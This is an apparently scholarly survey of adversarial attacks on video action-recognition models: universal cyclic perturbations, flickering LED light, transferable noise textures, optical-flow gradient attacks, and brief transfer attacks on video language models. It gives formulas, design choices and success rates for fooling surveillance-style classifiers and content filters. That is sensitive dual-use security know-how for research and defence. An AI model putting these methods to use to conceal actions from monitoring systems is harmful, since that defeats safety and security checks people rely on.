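The attacker cannot compute a perturbation for a video that the camera has not yet recorded. An iterative attack such as PGD would have to process frames as fast as the camera records them, which takes computation proportional to $f \times b \times n$, where $f$ is the frame rate, $b$ the computation for one backward pass and $n$ the number of passes. Li and colleagues instead use a universal perturbation, as Wei and colleagues had done against a recurrent model in March. The attacker computes it in advance and only has to add it to each frame during the attack.

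An attacker can choose which photographs to alter, but on a live feed nobody knows in advance which frames will show the target action, so the attacker has to perturb them all. An ordinary universal perturbation would then make the model mislabel all actions, and operators will become suspicious if their system suddenly reports many people doing unusual things. Li and colleagues therefore designed a "dual-purpose" perturbation, which makes the model misclassify one target action without changing its labels for other actions.

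The remaining obstacle is specific to video: the attacker does not know where each clip begins.

### Unknown clip boundaries

If the attacker adds perturbation frames $p_1$ to $p_{16}$ to the stream in a loop, a clip that begins with $p_1$ receives them in order, but a clip that begins five frames later receives $p_6$ to $p_{16}$ followed by $p_1$ to $p_5$. Knowing the first frame of the stream would not fix this misalignment if the stride is shorter than the clip, as it often is. With a stride of 8, each frame belongs to two clips, at positions eight apart, and the attacker can add only one perturbation to it.

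To see how much the position matters, Li and colleagues attacked all the UCF-101 test videos with the basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues had used on images. A frame in the middle of a video appears in 16 different clips, at positions 1 to 16. They computed a perturbation for each of these staggered clips and compared what the attack added to the same frame in each case. Their measure was the normalised correlation

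$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2},$$

which is 1 if perturbations $a$ and $b$ are identical apart from their size and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Between positions 5 and 9, the average correlation was 0.39. The other attacks they tried, from the same public software library, gave very similar results.

A correlation of 0.39 is low but far from zero. Two random patterns the size of a C3D frame would typically have a correlation of about 0.005, positive or negative. In a linear model, a perturbation with a correlation of 0.39 to the most effective one of the same L2 norm would be 39% as effective. The two clips also differ in more than position, since they share only 12 of their 16 frames. The correlation therefore shows that the attack adds different patterns, but it does not prove that a pattern computed for one position would fail at another.

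Li and colleagues tested that directly by shifting the perturbation relative to the clip and measuring how often the attack still worked. The success rate fell as the shift grew, then rose again as the shift approached 15 frames. Because the perturbation repeats every 16 frames, a shift of 15 frames in one direction is the same as a shift of one frame in the other. They call the drop in success at intermediate shifts the boundary effect.

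Training on more varied clips does not remove this problem. Li and colleagues had already trained their universal perturbations on clips with every possible stride, which accounts for any video content a perturbation might be added to. But during training, the perturbation itself was always added in one piece.

### A generator trained against a fixed classifier

Li and colleagues produce the perturbation with a generator, a network that takes 100 random numbers $z$ and returns a 16-frame clip $G(z)$. Its five layers enlarge the input to the size of a C3D clip. The last layer limits every value to between −1 and 1. Multiplying these values by 10 gives an L-infinity budget of 10 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the same budget Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used for images.

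In each training step, the attacker adds the generator's output to real clips, runs C3D on the result and computes how to change the generator's parameters to improve the attack. The gradient passes backwards through C3D to reach the generator, so the attacker needs white-box access. C3D's parameters do not change.

Li and colleagues describe their setup as similar to a generative adversarial network (GAN) and call C3D the discriminator. In a GAN, the generator produces fake images or videos and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so the two networks train against each other. Here only the generator is trained, and it produces a perturbation for existing videos instead of a new video. C3D stays fixed and classifies actions, not whether a video is real. Training is therefore an ordinary optimisation problem with a single loss, and the attacker could also adjust the perturbation's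 602,112 values directly, without a generator. Li and colleagues took the design from an attack on image classifiers that was meant to explore many different universal perturbations, but they needed only one that works.

### The two-part loss and the cyclic shift

Write $T$ for the training clips that show the target action, $S$ for all the others and $Q(x+\delta)$ for the probability that C3D assigns to the correct label of clip $x$ after the attacker adds $\delta$. The generator for the dual-purpose perturbation minimises

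$$\lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\big(1-Q(x+G(z))\big) \;+\; \sum_{x \in S} -\log Q(x+G(z)).$$

The first sum falls as C3D's confidence in the target action falls, and uses the same expression as the loss of Wei and colleagues. The second is the standard loss for training a classifier and falls as C3D's confidence in the correct labels of other actions rises. A larger $\lambda$ favours hiding the target action over keeping other actions correctly classified. Li and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ to 1.

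Both parts concentrate on clips where the attack is failing, and clips that already behave as the attacker wants contribute almost nothing.

UCF-101 has 100 other actions for each target action, so the second sum could easily outweigh the first. Li and colleagues kept only a tenth of the clips of other actions and filled half of each training batch with clips of the target action.

A clip can start at any frame of the repeating perturbation, so the researchers require every cyclic shift of the perturbation to work. Suppose a clip has only four frames and the perturbation consists of frames A, B, C and D. The attacker adds these frames to the stream in a repeating sequence, and a clip can receive ABCD, BCDA, CDAB or DABC, depending on where it starts.

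| First frame of the clip | Perturbation that the clip receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A |
| 3 | C D A B |
| 4 | D A B C |

A clip starting at frame 5 receives A B C D again. If all four versions fool the model, the attacker no longer needs to know where clips begin. The frames only have to work in this repeating order, since D always follows C and A always follows D. The perturbation can therefore still contain movement, such as a texture drifting across the picture, as long as it loops.

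With C3D's 16 frames there are 16 versions. Let $\mathrm{Roll}(p,o)$ be the perturbation $p$ after a cyclic shift of $o$ frames. The loss becomes

$$\sum_{o} \Big[\, \lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\big(1-Q(x+\mathrm{Roll}(G(z),o))\big) + \sum_{x \in S} -\log Q(x+\mathrm{Roll}(G(z),o)) \Big].$$

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues describe shifting the perturbation by a random number of frames during training. Over many steps, this covers all 16 terms of the outer sum without computing every term at each step.

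They also tried a simpler solution, in which the generator produces one frame and the attacker adds it to every frame of the video. All 16 shifts are then identical, so it doesn't matter where the clip boundaries fall. The perturbation has 37,632 values instead of 602,112, which makes it easier to store and send. Li and colleagues suggested that an attacker might put it on a transparent foil over the camera lens and so need no access to the video stream.

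### Results for three target actions

Li and colleagues report detailed results for one action from UCF-101 and two gestures from Jester. When the clip boundaries were known, the plain universal perturbation made C3D misclassify 84.01% of the "apply lipstick" clips, but only 45.2% of the other clips were still classified correctly. C3D mistook "biking" for "golf swing", for example. The dual-purpose perturbation made C3D misclassify 84.49% of the "apply lipstick" clips, and 88.03% of the other clips were still classified correctly.

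The next table gives the averages over all 16 alignments between perturbation and clip. "Unshifted" means a dual-purpose perturbation trained without the cyclic shift.

| Target action | Perturbation | Target clips misclassified | Other clips still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply lipstick (UCF-101) | None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| | Unshifted | 68.26% | 84.19% |
| | Cyclic | 84% | 87.52% |
| | Repeated frame | 87.58% | 83.37% |
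| Sliding hand right (Jester) | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| | Unshifted | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| | Cyclic | 85.14% | 81.03% |
| | Repeated frame | 84.64% | 80.04% |
| Shaking hand (Jester) | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| | Unshifted | 57.78% | – |
| | Cyclic | 79.03% | unclear |
| | Repeated frame | 70.92% | 54.83% |

Errors in the paper make two entries uncertain. Li and colleagues reverse the cyclic perturbation's two averages when they compare it with the repeated frame on UCF-101, so the repeated frame's figures, 87.58% and 83.37%, may also be reversed. For the shaking hand, they report that 57.78% of other gestures are still classified correctly under the cyclic perturbation, but elsewhere they give the same number as the unshifted perturbation's success rate on the target.

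The cyclic shift raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points on the lipstick clips, 33 on the sliding hand and 21 on the shaking hand. In one lipstick clip that Li and colleagues examined in detail, the unshifted perturbation worked at only 4 of the 16 alignments (0, 1, 2 and 15), while the cyclic one worked at all of them. When the boundaries are known, the unshifted perturbation does slightly better on the lipstick clips, since its generator had only one alignment to learn. Even without the shift, the attack succeeded on about two thirds of the lipstick clips and half of the sliding-hand clips, so the boundary effect is less severe than the problem's description suggests.

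The claim of stealth is less well supported. On UCF-101, the cyclic perturbation raises the error rate on other actions from 8.2% to about 12.5%, which an operator might overlook. With the sliding hand as the target, the error rate on other gestures rises from 9.6% to 19%. With the shaking hand as the target, the repeated frame leaves barely half of the other gestures correctly classified. Li and colleagues call this result reasonable, but they had rejected the plain universal perturbation as too conspicuous because it left 45.2% correctly classified. They also acknowledge that an operator may notice a wrong label that does not fit the scene, such as a baseball player labeled as applying make-up.

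All these rates are for individual clips. A live system classifies the same action in several overlapping windows and smooths the scores. If a fall produces ten clips, the system could still detect it from the one or two that the attack fails to change, but smoothing might also hide those clips. The 84% therefore doesn't measure the share of falls or thefts that such an attack would conceal, which would require a test of the complete system.

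### What the repeated frame suggests about motion

On UCF-101, repeating the same perturbation on every frame worked about as well as letting it change from frame to frame, even though a repeated perturbation adds no movement to the video. Li and colleagues attribute this to the dataset. Many actions in UCF-101 look different even in a still picture, so C3D can classify them without relying much on motion. Gestures in Jester, by contrast, often differ only in their movement.

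The arithmetic of C3D's first layer supports their explanation. Each filter there spans three frames. Take a filter that gives one pixel the weights −1, 0 and 1 in those frames, so that it measures how the brightness changes. If an attacker adds the same value $v$ to that pixel in all three frames, the response changes by

$$-v + 0 + v = 0.$$

Away from the ends of the clip, the repeated frame does not change the output of such a filter. A filter with the weights 1, 1 and 1 responds to the pixel's appearance, and its output changes by $3v$. Later layers are not linear and mix appearance with motion, but the perturbation can only reach them through earlier filters that respond at least partly to appearance. If C3D had relied mainly on motion, a repeated frame should have done much less damage.

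The cyclic perturbations also differ between the datasets. On UCF-101, their 16 frames look alike, while on Jester they change visibly over time. The cyclic requirement favours similar frames, because a constant pattern satisfies it automatically, but it applied to both datasets and so doesn't explain the difference by itself.

The sliding hand complicates this account. It comes from Jester, where motion should matter most, yet the repeated frame was almost as effective as the cyclic perturbation (84.64% against 85.14%). Li and colleagues point out that Jester has another gesture with nearly the same movement, "sliding two fingers right", so the attacker only has to disguise the shape of the hand to make the model confuse the two. The shaking hand has no such similar gesture, and there the repeated frame was about 8 percentage points less effective than the cyclic perturbation. The lipstick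 clips also had a similar class, "apply eye makeup", which was the wrong label in the clip that Li and colleagues examined in detail.

The success of a repeated frame may thus depend as much on the other available labels as on the dataset. Li and colleagues report similar results for other target actions in UCF-101 but give no figures. A targeted attack would separate the two explanations. If a repeated frame could make C3D label "apply lipstick" clips as an action with entirely different movement, such as "bowling", the case that C3D largely ignores motion on UCF-101 would be much stronger.

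### The flickering attack

Pony and colleagues took the opposite approach, with a perturbation that varies from frame to frame but is uniform within each frame. It adds the same amounts of red, green and blue to every pixel. Their version of I3D takes 90 frames, so the perturbation consists of 270 numbers, while the clip has more than 13 million values. A coloured light bulb can produce such a perturbation, but a foil on a lens cannot.

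The attack is white-box and targets I3D's colour network, trained on Kinetics-400. With $\delta_t$ for the three colour offsets in frame $t$ and $T$ for the number of frames, Pony and colleagues penalise two properties:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \Big( \|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}\|_2^2 \Big).$$

$D_1$ keeps the offsets small. The first part of $D_2$ discourages differences between neighbouring frames, which viewers see as flicker, and the second part discourages sudden spikes. The rest of the loss drops to zero once a wrong label outscores the correct one by a chosen margin, and after that the optimiser only makes the perturbation less visible.

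A larger perturbation can be less noticeable than a smaller one. For one juggling video, penalising only the perturbation's size gave an average offset of 2.97% of the brightness range, while penalising only its changes over time gave 7.45%. Pony and colleagues found the second version less noticeable because its colours changed more smoothly.

Perturbations computed for single videos fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of 1% of the pixel range. A universal perturbation, computed on 20,000 videos and tested on 5,000 others, had a fooling rate of 93.0%, but its average offset was 15.5%. That is about 40 on the scale of 255, four times the largest change that Li and colleagues allowed for any pixel, and the fooling rate depends heavily on how large a change is allowed.

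| Largest allowed offset (share of range) | Universal flicker | Random flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 8–12% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 14–24% |
| 15% | 78.1% | 20–34% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 32–48% |

The last column covers three kinds of random flicker, including the universal perturbation with its values shuffled. At the 20% limit, random flicker fooled I3D in a third to a half of cases, so part of the attack's success comes from disturbing the video strongly, and the rest depends on the particular sequence of colours.

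Pony and colleagues also faced the boundary problem, since a light bulb's changes cannot be timed to the start of the classifier's clip. They solved it as Li and colleagues did, by shifting the perturbation cyclically by a random number of frames during training. The resulting universal perturbation fooled I3D on 83.1% of videos without synchronisation. Its average offset was larger, at 18.0%, but the sequence was slightly smoother.

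For the physical demonstration, the researchers controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi while someone performed actions in front of a camera. They ran the bulb at about half its maximum brightness, so it could get both brighter and dimmer, and calibrated its colours to the camera. They also smoothed the flicker because the bulb needs time to change. The camera recorded 25 frames per second, so a 90-frame clip covered 3.6 seconds, and the label changed only some time after the flicker began.

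In one version of the demonstration, Pony and colleagues recorded the scene and computed a perturbation for the action in it. When they played the perturbation in a similar scene, with different clothes and positions, the model classified "ironing" as "drawing". In the other version, they used a universal perturbation, which needed no recording, but viewers could see the flicker. They suggest that this would still work where nobody is watching, or where viewers notice a flickering light without suspecting an attack. They show both versions in example videos but report no success rate for either, so it remains unknown how reliably the attack works in a real room.

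### Universal perturbations without access to the model

Both the generator and the flickering attack use the target's gradients, but flicker computed on one model also transfers to others. At the 20% limit, a universal flicker computed on the R(2+1)D model fooled another model, R3D, on 74.6% of videos. Flicker computed on R3D itself fooled it on 90.3%, and the best random flicker fooled it on 57.6%.

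Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, designed a universal attack for transfer from the start. The attacker, who must still be able to alter the video, needs only a public video model as a substitute and some labelled videos, and does not have to query the target at all. Their perturbation, U3D, is a moving texture made with a formula from computer graphics. One version uses Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that artists use for natural-looking surfaces. For a pixel at position $(x,y)$ in frame $t$, the formula adds up several copies of the pattern $p$ at different scales:

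$$N(x,y,t) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{\Lambda} p\!\left(\frac{2^\ell x}{\lambda_x},\; \frac{2^\ell y}{\lambda_y},\; \frac{2^\ell t}{\lambda_t}\right).$$

The wavelengths $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_y$ and $\lambda_t$ determine how quickly the texture changes across the picture and over time. Each additional term doubles the level of detail, up to a limit set by $\Lambda$. A sine function then turns the result into a pattern with bounded values. The attacker only has to find these few settings, compared with 270 numbers for the flicker and 602,112 for the cyclic perturbation.

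Xie and colleagues look for noise settings that change the substitute model's internal features as much as possible, because different models tend to share such features. They search with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. The search also covers shifts in time, so the attacker can start the perturbation at any moment. Once the settings are known, generating the noise takes about 0.015 seconds per frame, which is fast enough for a live feed.

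The U3D paper reports higher success rates than earlier universal perturbations with smaller changes to the video, and only slight improvement from adding queries to the target. It also reports that AdvIT detects the perturbations of Li and colleagues but not U3D, which also got past the other defences tested. The paper's criticism that the earlier work adapts image perturbations frame by frame seems misplaced, because the generator of Li and colleagues produces all 16 frames together and trains them as a loop.

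Other researchers have since developed different universal attacks on video. *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019) puts the universal perturbation on extra frames at the end of the video. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) computes universal video perturbations on image models, so the attacker doesn't have to run a video model during the optimisation.

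## November 2018: attacking a classifier that reads motion

The attacks of March and July 2018 need unbroken gradients from the model's output back to the pixels. In the motion half of a two-stream model, a separate algorithm interrupts those gradients by turning the frames into optical flow before the network receives them. In November 2018, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues at Duke University published a way around this in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*. They replaced the algorithm with a neural network that also computes optical flow, which let them trace the classifier's loss back to individual frames. At the smallest perturbation they tested, their strongest attack reduced accuracy on UCF-101 clips from 74.01% to 3.80%. Against models that used standard flow algorithms, the same attack at the same setting reduced accuracy by only 3 to 7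 percentage points.

### Why standard optical flow blocks the gradient

TV-L1, one of the standard algorithms, searches for the flow field $u$ that best explains how frame $I_1$ became frame $I_2$. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\sum_{p} \Big( \lambda\,\big|I_2(p+u(p)) - I_1(p)\big| + |\nabla u(p)| \Big)$$

over all pixels $p$. The first term is large if a pixel's brightness differs from that of the point to which it has supposedly moved. The second is large where neighbouring pixels move differently, so it favours smooth motion. Farneback's algorithm, an older alternative, approximates the area around each pixel with a quadratic polynomial and estimates how far the polynomial has shifted.

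Both algorithms return a flow field but not its derivative with respect to the frames. Inkawhich and colleagues call them non-differentiable in one place and "nontrivially differentiable" in another. The second description is more accurate, since one could in principle differentiate through many of the steps, though the usual software doesn't. An attacker can still compute how the classifier's loss responds to changes in the flow field, but can only alter the frames, and there may be no small change to them that produces the desired flow.

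FlowNet2 is a convolutional network that computes the flow between two frames, so its derivatives are as easy to compute as those of any other network. Inkawhich and colleagues fine-tuned it to imitate TV-L1, using flow fields that TV-L1 had computed from UCF-101. They trained three copies of ResNet-152, an image network, to classify actions, one each on flow from FlowNet2, TV-L1 and Farneback. The FlowNet2 version was the most accurate, so using FlowNet2 did not give them an unusually weak model to attack.

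Each clip has 11 frames, which give ten flow fields, and covers just under a second at 12 frames per second.

### Tracing the loss back to a frame

Number the frames $x_1$ to $x_{11}$ and write $u_n = F(x_n, x_{n+1})$ for the flow field that FlowNet2 computes from frames $n$ and $n+1$. The classifier's loss $J$ depends on the frames only through these fields. Frame 5 enters two of them: it is the second frame of the pair that produces $u_4$ and the first frame of the pair that produces $u_5$. By the chain rule, the gradient for any frame between the first and the last is therefore

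$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_{n-1}}\frac{\partial u_{n-1}}{\partial x_n} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_n}\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial x_n}.$$

The first frame has only the second term and the last frame only the first.

The two terms can have opposite signs, because a change that makes an object appear to move further between frames 4 and 5 may make it appear to move less between frames 5 and 6. Suppose that brightening one pixel of frame 5 raises the loss by 2 through $u_4$ and lowers it by 3 through $u_5$. The total effect is −1, so the attacker should darken the pixel. An attacker who considered only $u_4$ would brighten it, which would lower the loss.

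### Choosing which frames to perturb

All three versions of the attack are untargeted and use the fast gradient sign method with a step of $\varepsilon$. The "one-shot" version perturbs all 11 frames after a single backward pass.

The other two perturb one frame at a time and stop as soon as the label changes. They start with the most salient frame, meaning the one with the largest average gradient:

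$$S_n = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_n}[h,w]\right|,$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the frame's height and width. Inkawhich and colleagues took this measure from work on visualising image classifiers, but there is also a direct reason for it. If the loss were linear, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient would raise the loss by $\varepsilon HW S_n$. The most salient frame is then exactly the one whose perturbation does the most damage.

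The "iterative-saliency" version computes the gradient once and keeps the original order. The third version recomputes the gradient and the saliency of all frames after each failed attempt, though it cannot perturb the same frame twice. This requires up to 11 backward passes per clip instead of one.

### Results on UCF-101

The table gives the accuracy on single clips, with the average number of frames perturbed in successful attacks in brackets.

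| $\varepsilon$ | All frames | In order of saliency | Saliency recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 74.01% | 74.01% | 74.01% |
| 0.005 | 25.74% (11) | 25.25% (2.44) | 3.80% (2.94) |
| 0.015 | 23.63% (11) | 22.08% (2.23) | 0.78% (2.37) |
| 0.025 | 17.83% (11) | 15.79% (2.55) | 0.21% (2.15) |
| 0.035 | 12.90% (11) | 11.08% (2.75) | 0.08% (2.07) |

Inkawhich and colleagues do not give the unit of $\varepsilon$, but it is probably a fraction of the full pixel range, which would make the weakest setting about 1.3 out of 255 and the strongest about 9. They keep pixel values between 0 and 255, and on that scale even the strongest setting, 0.035, would be an invisible change. Yet they describe the perturbations as more obvious at higher settings.

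The preprint also gives two sets of figures for the recomputed version. The main results list 3.80% at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and 1.45% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, while the appendix lists 0.03 and 0.01 in a column of percentages. The appendix figures seem to be the same results written as fractions, 0.0380 and 0.0145, and truncated to two decimal places. The table above uses the main results.

The first two versions perform almost equally well because the saliency attack, if it doesn't succeed sooner, ends up perturbing all 11 frames exactly as the one-shot attack does. It can therefore never do worse, and it gains 0.5 to 2 points from clips where perturbing only some frames works but perturbing all of them does not.

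Accuracy under the one-shot attack drops by 48 points at the weakest setting, then declines slowly as the attack gets stronger. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that many clips lie close to a decision boundary and most of the others lie far from it. But their recomputed attack leaves only 3.80% of clips correctly classified, even though it changes each frame at most once, by the same $\varepsilon$, and so stays within the same L-infinity budget. Most of the clips still classified correctly after the one-shot attack were therefore also close to a boundary, but a single gradient step had failed to cross it.

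Nearly 60% of the successful saliency attacks needed only one frame, as did more than 40% of the successful recomputed attacks. In the March study, a perturbation to one frame could spread through the recurrent network's memory. This classifier has no such memory, but changing one frame alters two of its ten flow fields, or one if the frame is first or last. The clip is also much shorter than the 40-frame videos in the March study, so a single frame makes up more of it.

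In one example, the model classified a clip as rowing with 99.79% confidence. At $\varepsilon = 0.025$, the one-shot attack changed the label to breaststroke with 97.88% confidence. The saliency attack perturbed three frames and also produced breaststroke, with 93.12% confidence. The recomputed attack perturbed two frames and produced front crawl with 49.58% confidence. All the wrong labels involve water, and Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that water has a distinctive optical flow.

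They also attacked whole videos, for which the classifier averaged its predictions over non-overlapping clips. At the weakest setting, the one-shot attack lowered accuracy from 80.96% to 29.44%, and the recomputed attack lowered it to 3.91%. Averaging therefore gave hardly any protection, although the attacker could perturb as many clips as necessary.

### Transfer to TV-L1 and Farneback

An attacker may not know which flow algorithm the target uses. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on the FlowNet2 model and applied them to the models with TV-L1 and Farneback flow. The table gives the accuracy of these two models. The paper reports the TV-L1 model's accuracy without an attack as 70.72% in the main text but 69.61% with the transfer results.

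| $\varepsilon$ | TV-L1, all frames | Farneback, all frames | TV-L1, recomputed | Farneback, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 69.61% | 68.94% | 69.61% | 68.94% |
| 0.005 | 65.34% | 68.26% | 62.49% | 65.48% |
| 0.015 | 58.66% | 60.34% | 54.85% | 53.84% |
| 0.02 | 50.19% | 40.56% | 43.53% | 36.62% |
| 0.035 | 29.76% | 28.01% | 23.75% | 25.10% |

At the strongest setting, the recomputed attack fooled both models on about two thirds of the clips they had classified correctly. But this attack relies on more than transfer, because the attacker submits the clip to the target after perturbing each frame and stops if the label is wrong. That takes up to 11 queries per clip and gives the attacker up to 11 different perturbations to try. The one-shot attack needs no queries, so its results measure transfer better.

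Even with the extra attempts, recomputing the gradients helped much less than in the white-box attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.035$, it lowered accuracy by a further 13 points on the FlowNet2 model, 6 on the TV-L1 model and 3 on the Farneback model. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the recomputed perturbations fit the white-box model more closely without becoming more general.

Training FlowNet2 to imitate TV-L1 gave no consistent advantage against the TV-L1 model either. The one-shot attack damaged the TV-L1 model more than the Farneback model up to $\varepsilon = 0.015$, but less at higher values. Inkawhich and colleagues could not explain this. They did not test random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage at high $\varepsilon$ comes from disturbing the flow calculation in general.

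FlowNet2's own weakness may explain part of the gap between white-box and transferred attacks. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, pasted small circular patches into pairs of frames to disrupt the estimated flow. A patch covering 4.8% of the image increased FlowNet2's average error by 400%, and the errors spread far beyond the patch. A single patch trained against both FlowNet2 and another network tripled FlowNet2's error but raised the error of two classical algorithms, EpicFlow and LDOF, by only 3% and 0%.

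If the Duke attack worked partly by making FlowNet2 compute the wrong flow, replacing FlowNet2 with TV-L1 or Farneback would remove much of that effect. The evidence is indirect, because Ranjan and colleagues tested different classical algorithms and altered a small patch instead of whole frames. They also tested those algorithms only against patches computed on networks, so an attack designed for the algorithms might do better. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) later found that small changes to a network's architecture can prevent patch attacks, but that an attacker who can perturb the whole image can make the networks output any chosen flow field.

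### Does fooling the motion network fool the whole model?

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only the motion network. They argue that this compromises the entire two-stream model because the motion network is the more accurate of the two. In the original two-stream study, it reached 83.7% accuracy on UCF-101, while the frame network reached 73.0%. They add that any image attack would work on the frame network, but they did not test the combined model.

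When a two-stream model averages the two networks' probabilities, a wrong label wins only if its lead in one network is larger than the correct label's lead in the other. In the rowing example, the recomputed attack gave front crawl 49.58%, so its lead over rowing was at most 49.58 points. A frame network that gave rowing 50 points more than front crawl would have restored the correct label. This attack is likely to produce small leads because it stops as soon as the label changes. The frame network would need a much larger lead for rowing to overcome the one-shot attack, which gave breaststroke 97.88%.

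The frame network would also receive the perturbed frames, which might lower its confidence. An attacker could perturb the frames using the sum of both networks' losses, but the same limited changes would then have to work against both networks.

Later experiments partly support the argument. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested an action recognition model that combines frames, optical flow and audio, and found that perturbing any one input alone could make it fail. Their attack used the gradients of the combined model, so it could make the perturbed input strong enough to outweigh the others. It also altered the flow field directly, which someone who controls only the video cannot do.

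Attacks on the frame network can also lower the motion network's accuracy. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (2020) describes perturbations designed for a model that takes colour frames. On Something-Something V2, a dataset in which motion is especially important, a flow classifier's accuracy fell from 40.59% to 12.35% when the flow was computed from the perturbed videos.

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) tests a fused two-stream model with TV-L1 flow, but it uses a different kind of attack, a backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model later responds to a small trigger pattern. The attack succeeded on 68.5% of videos against the frame network, 15.2% against the motion network and 54.7% against both combined. Adding the largely unaffected motion network therefore lowered the success rate by only about 14 points. This suggests that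 one compromised network can often decide the result, but the compromised network here was the frame network, so the test gives little evidence about attacks through motion.

### Transfer attacks after 2018

Transfer between video models remained a side issue until 2021, when Wei, Chen and colleagues studied it in detail in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*. (This is a different Wei from the first author of the March 2018 attack.) They suspected that video models rely on different moments of a clip, so a perturbation fitted to one model misses the frames another relies on. To test this, they ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by importance to each of six models. One measure of importance was how much the loss rose when they replaced a frame with the average of its neighbours. The rankings were only weakly correlated between models.

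Their remedy is to compute the gradient on several versions of the clip, each shifted in time. With $\mathrm{Roll}$ again for a cyclic shift, the attack follows the combined gradient

$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\,\mathrm{Roll}\Big(\nabla J\big(\mathrm{Roll}(x+\delta,\,i)\big),\,-i\Big).$$

The attacker shifts each gradient back to the original frame order before adding it to the others, and the weights $w_i$ are larger for small shifts. With $L=7$, every step needs 15 gradients instead of one. The July 2018 attack on live feeds also used cyclic shifts, but it moved the perturbation relative to the video. This attack moves both together, to depend less on one model's sensitivity to timing.

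With changes of up to 16 out of 255, the perturbations fooled other models on an average of 61.56% of Kinetics-400 clips and 48.60% of UCF-101 clips. The method helped little when Wei and colleagues computed the perturbations on TPN, a model that seems less sensitive to timing. They also found that, unlike with images, one-step attacks usually transferred better than ten-step attacks, with success rates of 66.80% and 51.35% in one comparison. This agrees with the Duke result that more careful optimisation on one model brings little benefit on another. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, largely removed the ten-step attacks' disadvantage on Kinetics-400.

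There is still little research on transfer between video models compared with the work on images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) classifies more than one hundred attacks on image models. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that query attacks are more widely used on video models, even though they need many queries.

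Recent transfer attacks target models that answer questions about a video in words. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (January 2025), Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested an earlier attack that uses optical flow to select key frames and perturbs only those. It succeeded on 27.93% of questions against the model used to compute the perturbations, and on 8.70% to 18.76% against three others. One reason is that each model samples its own frames, which may not include the perturbed ones. Perturbing only a few salient frames, as Inkawhich and colleagues did, is therefore risky when the attacker does not know how the target samples the video.

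Huang and colleagues instead computed perturbations on a model for single images and text, then copied each one to the neighbouring frames. The attack used visual features, and it also used captions made from the correct answers to separate the picture from its description. It succeeded on 45.54% to 74.91% of questions across four video models, with an average of 57.98%.

Attackers can also exploit a public component that many systems share. The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* needs only a public foundation model and no knowledge of the target's task. It reduced AdaTAD's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 53.17% to 3.05%. AdaTAD, which locates actions in long videos, is a retrained version of the same foundation model, so the attacker knew much of its structure. Transfer to commercial models was weaker but still substantial. With changes of up to 16 out of 255, the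 attack succeeded on 48.8% of action recognition questions for Gemini-2.0-flash and 33.3% for GPT5-mini.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *BadWorld* (2026) describes attacks on world models, which generate video of what happens next in a scene. Perturbations computed on Matrix-Game-2.0 lowered another model, Astra, from 0.553 to 0.515 on an image-quality score. Perturbations computed on Astra lowered Matrix-Game-2.0 only from 0.659 to 0.645. *BadWorld* attributes the difference to the resizing needed to match the two models' resolutions, which probably damages fine perturbations.

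Leading video models have largely stopped using optical flow as a separate input. The six models in the 2021 transfer study took only colour frames, as do the current models that Xia, Ding and colleagues attacked in *Across Viewpoints and Time* (October 2026), among them V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and InternVideo2. Gradients run directly from the output of these models to the pixels, so a white-box attacker no longer needs a substitute for TV-L1. Xia and colleagues used these gradients to design a printed texture that stays attached to an object while the camera moves. On new clips, it changed 26.1% of V-JEPA 2's correct predictions of the next action, compared with 3.3% for a plain black patch. The texture was difficult to design because gradients from different videos and camera movements pulled it in conflicting directions.

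## Other ways to alter a video, 2017 to 2019: inserted images, learned transformations, borders and extra frames

Between 2017 and 2019, four groups of researchers attacked video classifiers by inserting still images into videos, passing clips through a trained network, putting a border around every frame or adding frames at the end. These methods differ from adding faint noise to the existing frames. Viewers could probably notice most of the changes, but they would still be able to follow the original video. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to get a forbidden video past an automatic filter.

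### Inserting images where the classifier looks

In March 2017, Google introduced the Cloud Video Intelligence API, which labelled the contents of a whole video and of each shot, and listed the times at which the shots changed. That month, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested it with three of Google's own sample videos and four photographs, of a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop, in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*.

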